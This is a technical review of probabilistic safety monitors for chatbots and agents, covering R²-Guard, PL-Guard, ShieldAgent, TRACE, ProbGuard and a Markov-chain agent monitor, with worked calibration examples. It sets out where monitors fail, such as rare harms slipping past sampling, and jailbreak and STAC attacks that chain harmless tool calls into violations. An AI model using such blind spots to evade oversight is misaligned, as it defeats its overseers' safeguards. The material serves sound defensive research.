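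In a further paper, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) objected that the reply had used a test problem without the relevant ambiguity, and they built one that had it. Their networks saw pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and were trained only on whether the two digits differed. All 20 training runs learned to answer that question, but in 11 of them the network confidently swapped the digits, reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The data can't settle which reading is right, so when the digits differ, a well-calibrated model would split its belief between "0 then 1" and "1 then 0". Two independent probabilities can't express this split. Each would have to be 50%, which spreads the belief evenly over all four possible pairs and gives only a 50% probability that the digits differ.

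R²-Guard's detectors learned their categories separately, from labelled data, so the part of the dispute that concerns training hardly affects it. But R²-Guard is still subject to the limit on what a product of scores can express. Its rules add some dependence between categories, but the rules' weights are the same for every prompt.

### Probabilistic circuits

Exact inference doesn't require independence, as van Krieken and colleagues point out. Probabilistic circuits can represent detectors whose outputs duplicate each other and still compute exact answers quickly. A circuit has three kinds of node. Input nodes hold simple distributions, usually over one variable. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages of theirs.

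For example, take the two command monitors from the base-rate calculation. Each catches 90% of harmful commands and flags 1% of safe ones, 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, and the second monitor is a copy of the first. Write $[H]$ for an input node that is 1 if the command is harmful and 0 otherwise, $[A]$ and $[B]$ for the two monitors' flags, and a bar for the opposite. The circuit is

$$0.001\,[H]\bigl(0.9\,[A][B]+0.1\,[\bar A][\bar B]\bigr)+0.999\,[\bar H]\bigl(0.01\,[A][B]+0.99\,[\bar A][\bar B]\bigr)$$

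For a harmful command with two flags, the circuit returns $0.001\times0.9=0.0009$. Setting both $[H]$ and $[\bar H]$ to 1 and evaluating the circuit again gives 0.01089, the probability of two flags whether or not the command is harmful. The ratio is 8.3%, the correct probability of harm for a monitor and its copy. Each product assumes independence, but Peharz notes that a weighted sum of such products usually doesn't, so the circuit can represent two flags that always agree.

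Setting nodes to 1 in this way works only if the circuit has certain structural properties. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) defines the three main ones, and Peharz derives which questions each one makes easy to answer.

| Property | Requirement | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | All inputs of a sum node cover the same variables | Each sum is a proper mixture of distributions |
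| Decomposability | The inputs of a product node have no variables in common | With smoothness: marginal and conditional probabilities, expectations and covariances |
| Determinism | In any fully specified case, at most one input of a sum node is non-zero | With decomposability: the most probable explanation |

The sum rule gives a marginal probability, and the product rule gives a conditional probability. The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of values for all the variables, and a reviewer could use it to see what probably happened in a flagged case.

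Decomposability matters most because it means the factors of a product have no variables in common, so each factor can be summed separately. If two factors both contained $A$, summing them separately over $A$ would include impossible combinations in which $A$ is true in one factor and false in the other. Smoothness matters less, and Peharz calls it "a bit of a cosmetic property" because people can usually restore it by rewriting the circuit. The example has all three properties.

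Leland (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, notes that the time to compute a marginal probability in a smooth and decomposable circuit grows in proportion to the number of connections in the circuit. That number can become unmanageable when a circuit has to imitate a language model, but this is much less of a problem with a few dozen safety categories. Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, trained circuits with up to 2 billion connections on a single graphics card.

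### R²-Guard's cluster-by-cluster version

The full sum in R²-Guard runs over $2^n$ worlds, or about 2.1 million for 20 categories and the verdict. Kang and Li offer a second version, called a probabilistic circuit, to reduce this number. An algorithm clusters the categories according to the rules that connect them, so that the self-harm categories form one cluster and the sexual ones another. R²-Guard then applies the Markov logic formula to the first cluster together with "unsafe", uses the result as the new score for "unsafe", and moves on to the next cluster. If the 20 categories form four clusters of five, it considers only $4\times2^6=256$ worlds.

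This procedure returns only the updated score for "unsafe", whereas a circuit in the sense just described represents a joint distribution that can be used to answer many different questions. The score is still exact as long as no rule connects categories in different clusters, because each cluster contributes its own factor to the odds formula, and multiplying the factors one at a time gives the same result as multiplying them all at once. The local calculations can't apply a rule that crosses clusters, because no cluster contains both of its categories.

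*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) illustrates the system with an example in which a woman who has been drinking finds herself in bed with a stranger and wants to hurt herself to numb the pain. The paper reports some of the detectors' scores: 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for intent to self-harm, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for "unsafe". The full network raises the "unsafe" score to 0.63, and the cluster version raises it to 0.65. The difference could come from rules lost between clusters or from separately fitted weights. The detectors' original scores also contradict a rule, because intent to self-harm implies self-harm but has the higher score.

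The paper calls the raised probability more appropriate, since the prompt is unsafe and the threshold is 0.5. That is a reason to base the verdict on 0.63 rather than 0.48, but a single example can't show whether 63% of prompts with such scores are unsafe.

The cluster version needed 0.0062 seconds of inference per prompt, about 6% of the full network's 0.1123 seconds. But the detectors take up most of the running time, so the total time per prompt fell only from 1.45 to 1.35 seconds. At this scale, the full sum is probably fast enough for a developer to use.

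### Weights from simulated scores

The rule weights have to come from somewhere. One option, which Kang and Li call real learning, is to fit them to labelled prompts. Their other option, pseudo-learning, needs no prompts at all:

1. Draw a random score between 0 and 1 for every category.
2. Discard the draw if it breaks an implication, for example if "instructions for self-harm" scores above 0.5 and "self-harm" below.
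3. Label the draw "unsafe" if any category scores above 0.5, and "safe" otherwise.
4. Adjust the weights until R²-Guard's probabilities fit these labels as well as possible.

The labels in step 3 come from the maximum score, the method that R²-Guard is meant to improve on. With five unrelated categories, 97% of the simulated cases would count as unsafe under these labels. Nothing in the training procedure ties R²-Guard's output to how often real prompts are harmful.

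Pseudo-learning can't correct for double counting either, because that requires data in which the two identical detectors agree, and step 1 draws their scores separately. In principle, smaller weights would fix the problem. A weight of about 0.7 on each detector would bring the answer back to 0.58, at least for that score. Real learning could detect the overlap if the training prompts resembled the later ones.

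Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with other guards on six sets of safe and unsafe prompts, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This measure averages a monitor's precision as the threshold drops and it catches more of the harmful cases. Both versions of R²-Guard averaged 0.869, compared with 0.816 for an ensemble that took the maximum score from the same detectors and 0.772 for Llama Guard alone. R²-Guard beat the ensemble on all six sets, by 0.02 to 0.11, with the largest gain on TwinSafety, a set that Kang and Li built themselves. Because R²-Guard and the ensemble use the same detectors, the comparison is good evidence that the rules improve the ranking of prompts.

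The AUPRC is not evidence about calibration because, like the AUROC, it uses only the order of the scores. Unlike the AUROC, it also depends on how common harm is in the test set. The 2024 evaluation does not include the ECE or any other measure of calibration.

The jailbreak results call for more caution. Across six attacks on a set of harmful prompts, R²-Guard flagged an average of 98.7% at a threshold of 0.5, and the ensemble flagged 74.7%. The gap was much smaller for two further attacks that reword the whole prompt. R²-Guard flagged 58.1% for one and 37.5% for the other, and the ensemble flagged 55.7% and 27.8%. The set contains no safe prompts, so the test can't measure false alarms. This matters because R²-Guard's direct rules push scores upwards, and a monitor that scores everything higher will catch more attacks at any fixed threshold. A fair test would compare the two at thresholds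 that flag the same share of safe prompts.

A developer can add a category to R²-Guard by adding a detector and a few rules, without retraining a language model. It probably makes sense to refit the weights each time, because under the odds formula every new direct rule raises the score of every prompt at least slightly.

### PL-Guard and the choice of the strongest rule

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, posted in August 2026) checks a chatbot's answers using ProbLog, a programming language that applies strict rules to facts with probabilities. After the chatbot drafts an answer, a language model judges a list of statements such as "the request concerns cyber abuse" and "the response gives steps". The system rescales the model's weights for "True" and "False" into a probability for each statement, as guard models do with "safe" and "unsafe". ProbLog then computes the probability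 of conclusions such as "the answer gives steps for cyber abuse". If the probability for a rule about unsafe answers exceeds 0.5, the chatbot refuses or rewrites the answer. If only the probability for a rule about needless refusals exceeds 0.5, the chatbot answers the request instead of refusing.

In one of the published traces, a user asked how to blow up a balloon. The model estimated a 0.867 probability that the draft was a refusal and a 0.621 probability that the context was harmless. ProbLog treated the two as independent and multiplied them, which gave 0.539, up to rounding, for a needless refusal. Without the independence assumption, the same scores are consistent with any probability from 0.488 to 0.621, a range that includes the threshold of 0.5.

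Chatterji and colleagues also ran into the problem of weak evidence adding up across rules. ProbLog can compute a seemingly natural risk score, the probability that at least one rule about unsafe answers applies. When a detailed policy has many such rules, this probability can be high even if no single rule has much support. For example, eight independent rules at 10% each give a combined 57%. PL-Guard therefore bases its decision on the strongest single rule. This avoids false alarms from long policies, but the number behind the decision is no longer the model's probability that the answer is unsafe.

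They tested the system on the 450 prompts of XSTest with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, as the chatbot. Unsafe compliance is the share of the 200 unsafe prompts to which the chatbot gave harmful help. Over-refusal is the share of the 250 safe prompts that it refused or needlessly restricted.

| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
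| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and caused 23 more refusals. It was stricter, but the experiment can't show whether it was also better at telling the cases apart, because a judge told to be stricter might have had the same results. The figures also depend on the grader. Another language model graded the answers for the table, while a simple check for refusal phrases put the judge's unsafe compliance at 38.5%.

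Making the rules more detailed, by going from 4 statements to 16, reduced unsafe compliance from 2.0% to 0.5% and over-refusal from 16.4% to 14.4%. Increasing the number to 24 changed neither rate.

Chatterji and colleagues state that the input scores are not calibrated, and one of their traces shows the consequence. A user asked how to get another person's official record, and the chatbot explained which office to contact. The model gave "the request is harmful" a score of 0.060 and "the response is harmful" a score of 0.107. ProbLog correctly multiplied them to get 0.006 and let the answer through. The grader counted the answer as harmful help, though the benchmark's label is debatable, since sending someone to the proper authority is arguably safe. The trace at least shows where the error arose, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding statements about third-party records and authorisation.

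### Rules for agents

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extended the approach to agents that use the web. A language model extracts rules from documents such as company policies, and the system sorts these rules by the type of action they concern, such as deleting data. Before the agent acts, tools and models label each statement in the relevant rules as true or false, so the probabilistic step that follows does not account for the uncertainty of those judgements. A Markov logic network then compares two worlds, one with the action and one without.

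Chen and colleagues found that the probability of a world was "usually unstable" as a basis for decisions, so they set the threshold on the difference between the two probabilities. Users can adjust that threshold, but they can't read it as the chance of harm they are willing to accept. On the paper's own benchmark, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. A language model that checked every rule separately identified about 72% and had a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

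In a more recent criticism, Mazza and Levi (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that weighted rules and probabilistic circuits can't express some policies, because they can't repeat a check over passages chosen along the way or let one answer determine the next question. For example, a policy might require a chatbot to call a human once a customer has complained three times without getting an answer. A monitor for this policy has to find the complaints, check what followed each one, and count those that went unanswered. Mazza and Levi's system has a language model translate the policy into ordinary program code, which puts narrow questions to small models and combines the answers. It had the highest average accuracy in their tests on four such tasks. The program returns a verdict and the answers behind it, but no probability.

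## TRACE and ProbGuard: predicting whether an unfinished response will become harmful

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A monitor that waits for the finished answer either delays it or reacts after the user has read it. A monitor that checks the answer as it is written could stop it after ten tokens, but often nothing harmful has appeared by then. For example, "Sure, here is how to make" may begin a recipe or instructions for a weapon, so the monitor has to predict how the answer will end.

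Write $x_{1:t}$ for the conversation up to token $t$, $n$ for the length of the finished text, and $J$ for a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one. The risk at token $t$ is the total probability of all the continuations that end up unsafe:

$$C_t=\sum_{x_{t+1:n}}p_{\text{LM}}(x_{t+1:n}\mid x_{1:t})\,J(x_{1:n})$$

This risk depends on the language model as well as the text, since the same ten tokens are more dangerous from a model that rarely abandons an answer it has started. For a fixed judge, $C_t$ is also a well-defined frequency, which anyone can check by having the model finish the same text many times.

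Calculating it exactly is hard because the sum has one term for every possible continuation. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ ways to add just 20 more. The model can compute the probability of any one continuation, but each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the sum can't be split into smaller, separate calculations. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang et al., 2023) points out that the calculation is often intractable even for a condition as simple as a keyword at the end of a sentence.

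TRACE (April 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the language model with a simpler model for which the sum is easy to compute. ProbGuard (August 2026) is based on keeping the language model and estimating the sum from a sample of continuations.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM), a kind of probabilistic circuit, also produces text token by token, but at each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the token at that position and of the next state. Once the state is known, the earlier text has no effect on what follows, which makes exact sums over continuations feasible.

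Zhang and colleagues used an HMM as a stand-in for a language model in order to force given keywords into a sentence. They sampled many texts from the language model and fitted the HMM to make those texts as probable as possible, a procedure called distillation. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) extended the method to properties of meaning, mainly toxicity. For GPT-2 Large, they sampled 10 million texts and trained an HMM with 4,096 states, which took about 20 hours on one graphics card.

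### TRACE's recursion

The judge has to be simple too, because a neural classifier would have to be run on every continuation separately. TRACE gives each token $x$ in the vocabulary a weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1, and treats the product of a text's token weights as the probability that the text is non-toxic.

Let $B_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position $t$, if the HMM is in state $z$ at that position. After the last token nothing remains, so $B_n(z)=1$. The earlier values follow by working backwards:

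$$B_t(z)=\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid z)\,g(z')\,B_{t+1}(z'),\qquad g(z')=\sum_x p(x\mid z')\,w(x)$$

Here $g(z')$ is the average weight of a token that the HMM produces in state $z'$. A similar recursion, running forwards, gives the probability of each current state in light of the text so far. The two together give what Weng and colleagues call the expected attribute probability:

$$\Pr(\text{non-toxic}\mid x_{1:t})=\prod_{i\le t}w(x_i)\;\sum_z p(z\mid x_{1:t})\,B_t(z)$$

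Suppose an HMM has two states, "calm" and "hostile". The probability of staying in the same state at each step is 0.9 for calm and 0.7 for hostile. Insults have a weight of 0.2 and all other tokens have a weight of 1. The calm state never produces insults, so its average weight is 1. The hostile state produces them half the time, so its average weight is 0.6.

| Tokens left | $B$ for calm | $B$ for hostile |
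|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.96 | 0.3 × 1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.907 | 0.3 × 1 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.590 |

Suppose two tokens are left, the text so far contains no insults, and the forward recursion gives an 80% probability of calm. The expected attribute probability is $0.8\times0.907+0.2\times0.590=0.84$, so the risk of a toxic text is 16%. Each additional token adds one row to the table, but the number of continuations grows exponentially. With 4,096 states, a row takes about 17 million multiplications. The rows don't depend on the text so far, so TRACE computes them once and reuses them for every response.

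TRACE then uses the result to choose the next token. It multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate by the expected attribute probability that the text would have with that candidate, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. For example, if the language model gives two harmless words a 50% probability each, and the HMM is 80% likely to be in the calm state after the first word but 20% likely after the second, the expected attribute probabilities are 0.84 and 0.65. The first word's probability then rises from 50% to 56%.

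### Steering results and what they say about the number

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring how readily models produce toxic text. They generated 25 continuations for each opening and scored them with the Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. Without TRACE, GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 25.4% of the openings. TRACE reduced this to 2.6%, or to 1.6% with a setting that exaggerates differences between candidates. DPO, a method that retrains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, also reached 2.6%, but its texts were less varied. On Gemma-2B, a small Google model, TRACE cut the rate from 23% to 2%.

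Generation took only about 10% longer with TRACE. Switching to a new attribute takes around ten seconds because only the token weights have to be refitted. The classifier that graded the results also supplied the scores used to fit the weights, which favours TRACE somewhat. But a language model that graded the Gemma texts separately also rated them less toxic with TRACE, which raised their score from 4.39 to 4.69 on a scale where 5 is non-toxic.

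Weng and colleagues built TRACE to steer generation and did not propose it as a monitor. Steering depends only on the ratios between the candidates' expected attribute probabilities, so TRACE would write the same text if every probability were half as large. A monitor that compares each probability with a threshold would behave very differently, so good steering is weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

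Before fitting TRACE's weights, Weng and colleagues deliberately pushed the Perspective scores towards 0 and 1 so that toxic texts would stand out more. Their formula turns a 40% probability of being non-toxic into 26%, and a 20% probability into 0.002%. This is sensible for steering, but TRACE's output would not match observed frequencies even if everything else about it were perfect.

### An exact answer for a different model

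The recursion adds no error of its own, but TRACE replaces both the judge and the language model with simpler versions.

The replacement judge ignores word order, because a product is the same in any order. Since no weight exceeds 1, adding a word can never make a text look less toxic, so "You are not an idiot" can't be rated less toxic than "you are an idiot". To measure the effect of these limits, Weng and colleagues fitted both kinds of classifier to the toxicity scores. The log loss was 0.386 for the product of weights and 0.007 for a neural classifier.

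The effect of replacing the language model is harder to assess. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes an HMM trained to imitate GPT-2 Large. The HMM gave almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one", although words such as "season" and "game" are likely only after the first.

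They also proved that, under an HMM with $H$ states, the text so far and its continuation can share at most $\log_2 H$ bits of information, because everything the HMM carries over has to pass through its current state. For 4,096 states, this is 12 bits. Identifying a single token from GPT-2's vocabulary can take up to 15.6 bits, so the HMM can't always retain even one token in full, let alone a user's request.

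Their remedy is to predict the HMM's current state from the language model's internal representation of the text. The recursion still works, because it needs only the state's probabilities. The change lowered perplexity by 10% to 15%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, so lower is better. The benefit was largest for the next few tokens. Generation took 14% longer than with the language model alone. The 12-bit limit still applies, because the continuation depends on the text only through the state.

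Larger HMMs model text better than smaller ones, but still much worse than neural models. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary HMM had a perplexity of 321 on the One Billion Word dataset. A much larger HMM with a more efficient structure reached 190, and a neural diffusion model had 40 or less.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, compared circuits with Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, and found two causes. One is how circuits form a prediction. An HMM averages the fixed token distributions of its states, so it can concentrate probability on a few tokens only if nearly all the weight falls on states that favor those same tokens. Language often calls for such concentrated predictions, for example after "the United States of". When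 Zhao and colleagues gave an HMM the kind of output layer that Transformers use, it roughly matched a small Transformer on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, but not on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. TRACE's recursion relies on the averaging, so with this change it could no longer compute the sum exactly.

The other cause is that a circuit's layout fixes which positions it can combine easily, whereas a Transformer selects the relevant earlier tokens separately for each text. To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues made two artificial datasets, one in which every token was immediately repeated and one in which the second half of each sequence copied the first. They then trained circuits with a layout suited to one dataset or the other.

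| Data | Circuit, suited layout | Circuit, other layout | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token repeated | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
| Second half copies first | 3.14 | 6.30 | 3.02 |

The figures are log losses. The circuit nearly matched the Transformer with the right layout, but with the wrong one it typically gave the correct token about 1/26 of the probability that the Transformer did. Real language needs both kinds of connection, often in the same sentence. Circuits that mix several layouts can represent more in theory, but a mixture of nine did no better on the Penn Treebank than the best single layout. The circuits in that test were tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how far a 4,096-state HMM falls short.

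All of these studies measure how well circuits predict tokens, and none measures the error in a risk estimate. A circuit would probably give similar risk estimates to cases that a language model would treat differently. Suppose two equally common kinds of request lead to unsafe answers 1% and 40% of the time. An HMM that can't tell their openings apart would at best report 20.5% for both. That estimate would be calibrated, but like the estimate of a monitor that always reports the base rate, it would be useless for telling the riskier requests from the safer ones.

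### ProbGuard: sampling the language model itself

The other way to estimate $C_t$ is Monte Carlo sampling, which doesn't require a simpler model. The language model finishes the text $N$ times, a judge labels each result, and the estimate is the share labelled unsafe. On average, this estimate equals the true risk for that language model and that judge, and its typical error is $\sqrt{C_t(1-C_t)/N}$. For a true risk of 50% and 16 continuations, the typical error is 12.5 percentage points.

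Doing this while a user waits would be expensive. With 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens, a single check could require more than 8,000 extra tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore did the sampling in advance and trained a guard model, ProbGuard, to predict its result. (An unrelated monitor for agents, by Wang and colleagues, has the same name.) The training data came from four steps:

1. Give a language model a harmful prompt and stop its answer after 5 to 15 tokens.
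2. Sample 16 continuations from that point.
3. Label each continuation with CalibEval, a judge model that Huang and colleagues trained themselves.
4. Use the share labelled unsafe as the target for ProbGuard.

A target based on 16 samples is noisy. But ProbGuard's training penalty is lowest when its forecast equals the average target for similar openings, so with enough examples much of the noise cancels out.

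For each token of the answer, ProbGuard receives an average of the 50 most probable candidates, weighted by their probabilities, whereas an ordinary guard receives only the token that the model chose. The alternatives are meant to provide information about where the answer may go, for example if the model came close to refusing. ProbGuard needs the language model's output probabilities but not its internal activations, so one ProbGuard can monitor different models.

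### Calibration results

The main test used the first ten tokens of answers by three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) to prompts from three safety datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.029 and an ECE of 3.7%. The best of the 13 other methods was Qwen3Guard-stream, a guard built to read unfinished answers, which scored 0.142 and 13.1%. ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations and the best ECE in eight.

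These Brier scores are not comparable with those of ordinary guards, because Huang and colleagues scored the forecast against the sampled share instead of the usual yes-or-no outcome. If the true risk and the forecast are both 30%, the expected score is 0.21 against single outcomes but only 0.013 against the share in 16 samples.

Most of the improvement seems to come from training on the sampled shares. Huang and colleagues trained a version of ProbGuard that receives only the chosen tokens, without the probabilities of the alternatives, and tested it on PKU, one of the three datasets. For answers by Qwen3-8B, the Brier score was 0.115 for Qwen3Guard-stream, 0.016 for the version with only chosen tokens, and 0.014 for the full ProbGuard. Including the alternatives' probabilities lowered the score more for Llama 3, from 0.029 to 0.023.

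In a test of several lengths, reading more of the answer improved the predictions only slightly, lowering the Brier score from 0.017 after 5 tokens to 0.016 after 20. Perhaps the prompt and the first few words usually determine whether a model will refuse.

The comparison with other methods is uneven because the published guards were not trained on the sampled shares. Most guards are trained to classify whether the text so far is unsafe, and after ten tokens the correct label is often "safe", even if the text is about to become dangerous. A fairer test would at least have refitted the guards' scores to those shares, as temperature scaling does for ordinary labels.

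### Sampling error when harm is rare

To choose the number of continuations, Huang and colleagues estimated the risk of the same openings with 8 to 128 samples and compared the resulting safe-or-unsafe decisions. With 16 samples, 3.6% of the decisions differed from those based on 128, and the risk estimates typically differed by 7 percentage points. The square of that difference, 0.005, is about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.014 in the same setting, so a good part of ProbGuard's apparent error there is probably noise in the targets.

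We can learn little about small risks from a flip rate of 3.6%. If the true risk is $C$, the probability that all $N$ continuations are safe is $(1-C)^N$, which is about 5% for $C=0.17$ and $N=16$. Sixteen safe continuations are therefore compatible with a risk of up to 17% at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Continuations | Decisions that differ from 128 samples | Highest risk compatible with no unsafe continuation |
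|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6% | 31% |
| 16 | 3.6% | 17% |
| 32 | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| 64 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| 128 | – | 2.3% |

Showing in this way that a risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 continuations, all of them safe. ProbGuard can partly overcome this limit by pooling many similar openings. If 1,000 openings each have a 1% risk, their 16,000 continuations will include about 160 unsafe ones, even though 85% of the openings will have none. But pooling works only if the openings are alike, and the guard can't learn about a rare danger absent from the samples.

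A combination of the two approaches might do better. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an HMM to guide Llama 3.1 8B towards answers in a required format, such as a valid function call, then reweights the samples to correct for the mismatch between the HMM and the language model. With this correction, the quality of the HMM mattered much less. Using 16 samples at a time, accuracy on function calls was 71.5% when the HMM had 1,024 states and 71.6% when it had 16,384.

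The same technique could in principle estimate rare risks with fewer samples. One would steer the samples towards harm, so that unsafe continuations turn up often, and then give each one less weight the more the steering had favoured it. This would still be slow, since the HMM made generation 3 to 10 times slower in Dang and colleagues' tests, depending on its size, compared with 1.1 times for TRACE. The estimate would also be too low if the steering rarely reached some kinds of harm.

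### The judge behind the targets

More sampling can't correct errors by the judge. On PKU, CalibEval recognised 94.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If these rates hold for the sampled continuations, the expected target for a true risk $C$ is

$$0.944\,C+0.058\,(1-C)$$

An opening with no risk would have an average target of 5.8%, whether Huang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations or 16,000. An opening with a 1% risk would have an average target of 6.7%. These targets are hard to tell apart, but the difference between 0% and 1% risk matters a lot for a monitor of ordinary traffic.

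ProbGuard's ECE of 3.7% doesn't reveal this problem, because CalibEval also labelled the test continuations, so the figure measures how well ProbGuard predicts CalibEval's verdicts. Those verdicts also reflect a particular idea of harm. GPT-5 flagged 41% of the responses that PKU labels safe and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 39%, about seven times CalibEval's rate, probably because they apply a stricter standard than the people who labelled the dataset. If GPT-5 had been the judge, many of the targets would have been much higher, and a guard trained on them could have been just as well calibrated.

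### Harmful prompts and ordinary traffic

All 3,000 training prompts were harmful, and the test prompts came from the same three safety datasets, so unsafe answers are far more common in both than in ordinary traffic. Although $C_t$ is the risk for one particular conversation and doesn't depend on other traffic, ProbGuard has to estimate it by generalising from similar conversations. It may have learned, for example, that answers beginning "Sure, here are the steps" often turn out unsafe, which was true for its training prompts but is false for most requests for help with a spreadsheet. ProbGuard also receives the prompt and may well distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, but a test on safety datasets can't establish how reliably it does so.

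Huang and colleagues also tested whether ProbGuard could stop jailbreaks after ten tokens. They applied six attacks to 100 prompts from each of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time on AdvBench and 37.8% on HarmBench. ProbGuard reduced these rates to 0.8% and 0.7%. Llama Guard 3 reduced them to 3.7% and 1.2%, even though its average Brier score in the calibration test was more than ten times as high as ProbGuard's. A guard needs only a suitable threshold to block well, not accurate probabilities, and Huang and colleagues had chosen every guard's threshold on held-out PKU data.

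Like R²-Guard's jailbreak test, this test included no safe prompts, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. That rate is especially important for a monitor that interrupts answers after ten tokens, because the user loses an answer that might have been fine and a reviewer has almost nothing to read.

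## A Markov chain that predicts an agent's safety violations

A household robot picks up a fork, puts it in the microwave and switches the microwave on. Only the last step is dangerous, so a monitor that judges one action at a time can't detect the danger until the robot is about to switch the microwave on. Monitoring software agents poses the same problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a family of attacks called STAC succeeds more than 90% of the time because it combines individually harmless calls into a violation.

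In *Pro2Guard*, Wang and Sun (2025) proposed a monitor that learns from recorded runs how often an agent in a given situation goes on to do something unsafe. They renamed it ProbGuard when they published the work in 2026 at ASE, a software engineering conference. The monitor is unrelated to the chatbot guard of the same name.

### From recorded runs to a probability

The Markov-chain ProbGuard gets its number in four steps:

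1. Describe every situation by a few true-or-false statements, called predicates, such as "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Each combination of answers is a state. With $k$ predicates there are at most $2^k$ states, and rules about the domain exclude the impossible ones.
2. Record the agent doing its task many times, and count how often each state follows each other state.
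3. Smooth the counts by adding 1 to every possible transition, including those that never occurred.
4. Give the resulting probabilities to a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a model is to have a stated property. Here the property is that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

If the agent left state $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, went to state $j$ on $n_{ij}$ of those occasions, and could have gone to $k_i$ different states, the smoothed estimate is

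$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

These estimates define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. This monitor reads the current state directly from the predicates, whereas the hidden Markov model in TRACE has to infer it from the text.

In the 2025 version's fork example, the probability of ever reaching "fork inside, microwave on" is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. With a limit of 5%, the monitor would let the task begin and step in when the fork goes into the microwave. The model checker, PRISM, takes about 0.43 seconds per calculation, but the chain doesn't change during use, so the monitor can store one probability for each state and look it up. With 16 states this takes 28 milliseconds, far less than the language model takes to choose its next action.

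### A small chain, and nine visits out of thirty

Suppose an agent is in one of two working states. From "normal" it moves to "risky" with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes safely. From "risky" it reaches "unsafe" with probability 0.3, returns to "normal" with probability 0.2, and otherwise finishes safely. Write $r$ for the risk of ever becoming unsafe from "risky", and $m$ for the risk from "normal". Each risk is an average over the possible next states:

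$$r=0.3+0.2\,m,\qquad m=0.2\,r$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $r=0.3+0.04\,r$, so $r=0.3/0.96=31.25\%$ and $m=6.25\%$. Paths that pass through "normal" add 1.25 percentage points to the 30% chance of going wrong immediately. A model checker solves one such equation per state and introduces only a small numerical error.

The 0.3 is much less certain. Suppose it comes from 30 recorded visits to "risky", 9 of which led directly to "unsafe". *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which also fits Markov chains to records of agents' runs, gives a formula for the uncertainty of each transition. Adding 1 to the count for each of the three possible next states gives a Beta(10, 23) posterior for this transition, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 47%. If the other estimates are correct, the corresponding range is 17% to 49% for the risk from "risky" and 3.4% to 9.8% for the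 risk from "normal". With 90 unsafe outcomes in 300 visits, the range for "risky" would narrow to 26% to 37%.

A monitor that halts the agent when the risk exceeds 30% would act on the estimate of 31.25%. Had 8 of the 30 visits gone wrong instead of 9, the estimate would have been 27.8% and the monitor would have let the agent continue. (Both figures leave out the smoothing.)

Smoothing matters most for rare events. If none of the 30 visits had led to "unsafe", the smoothed estimate would be 1 in 33, or 3%. This is a sensible precaution when the true probability is unknown, but if it is 1 in 1,000, the monitor overstates it thirtyfold. In a state that the agent never entered during recording, smoothing makes all possible next states equally likely.

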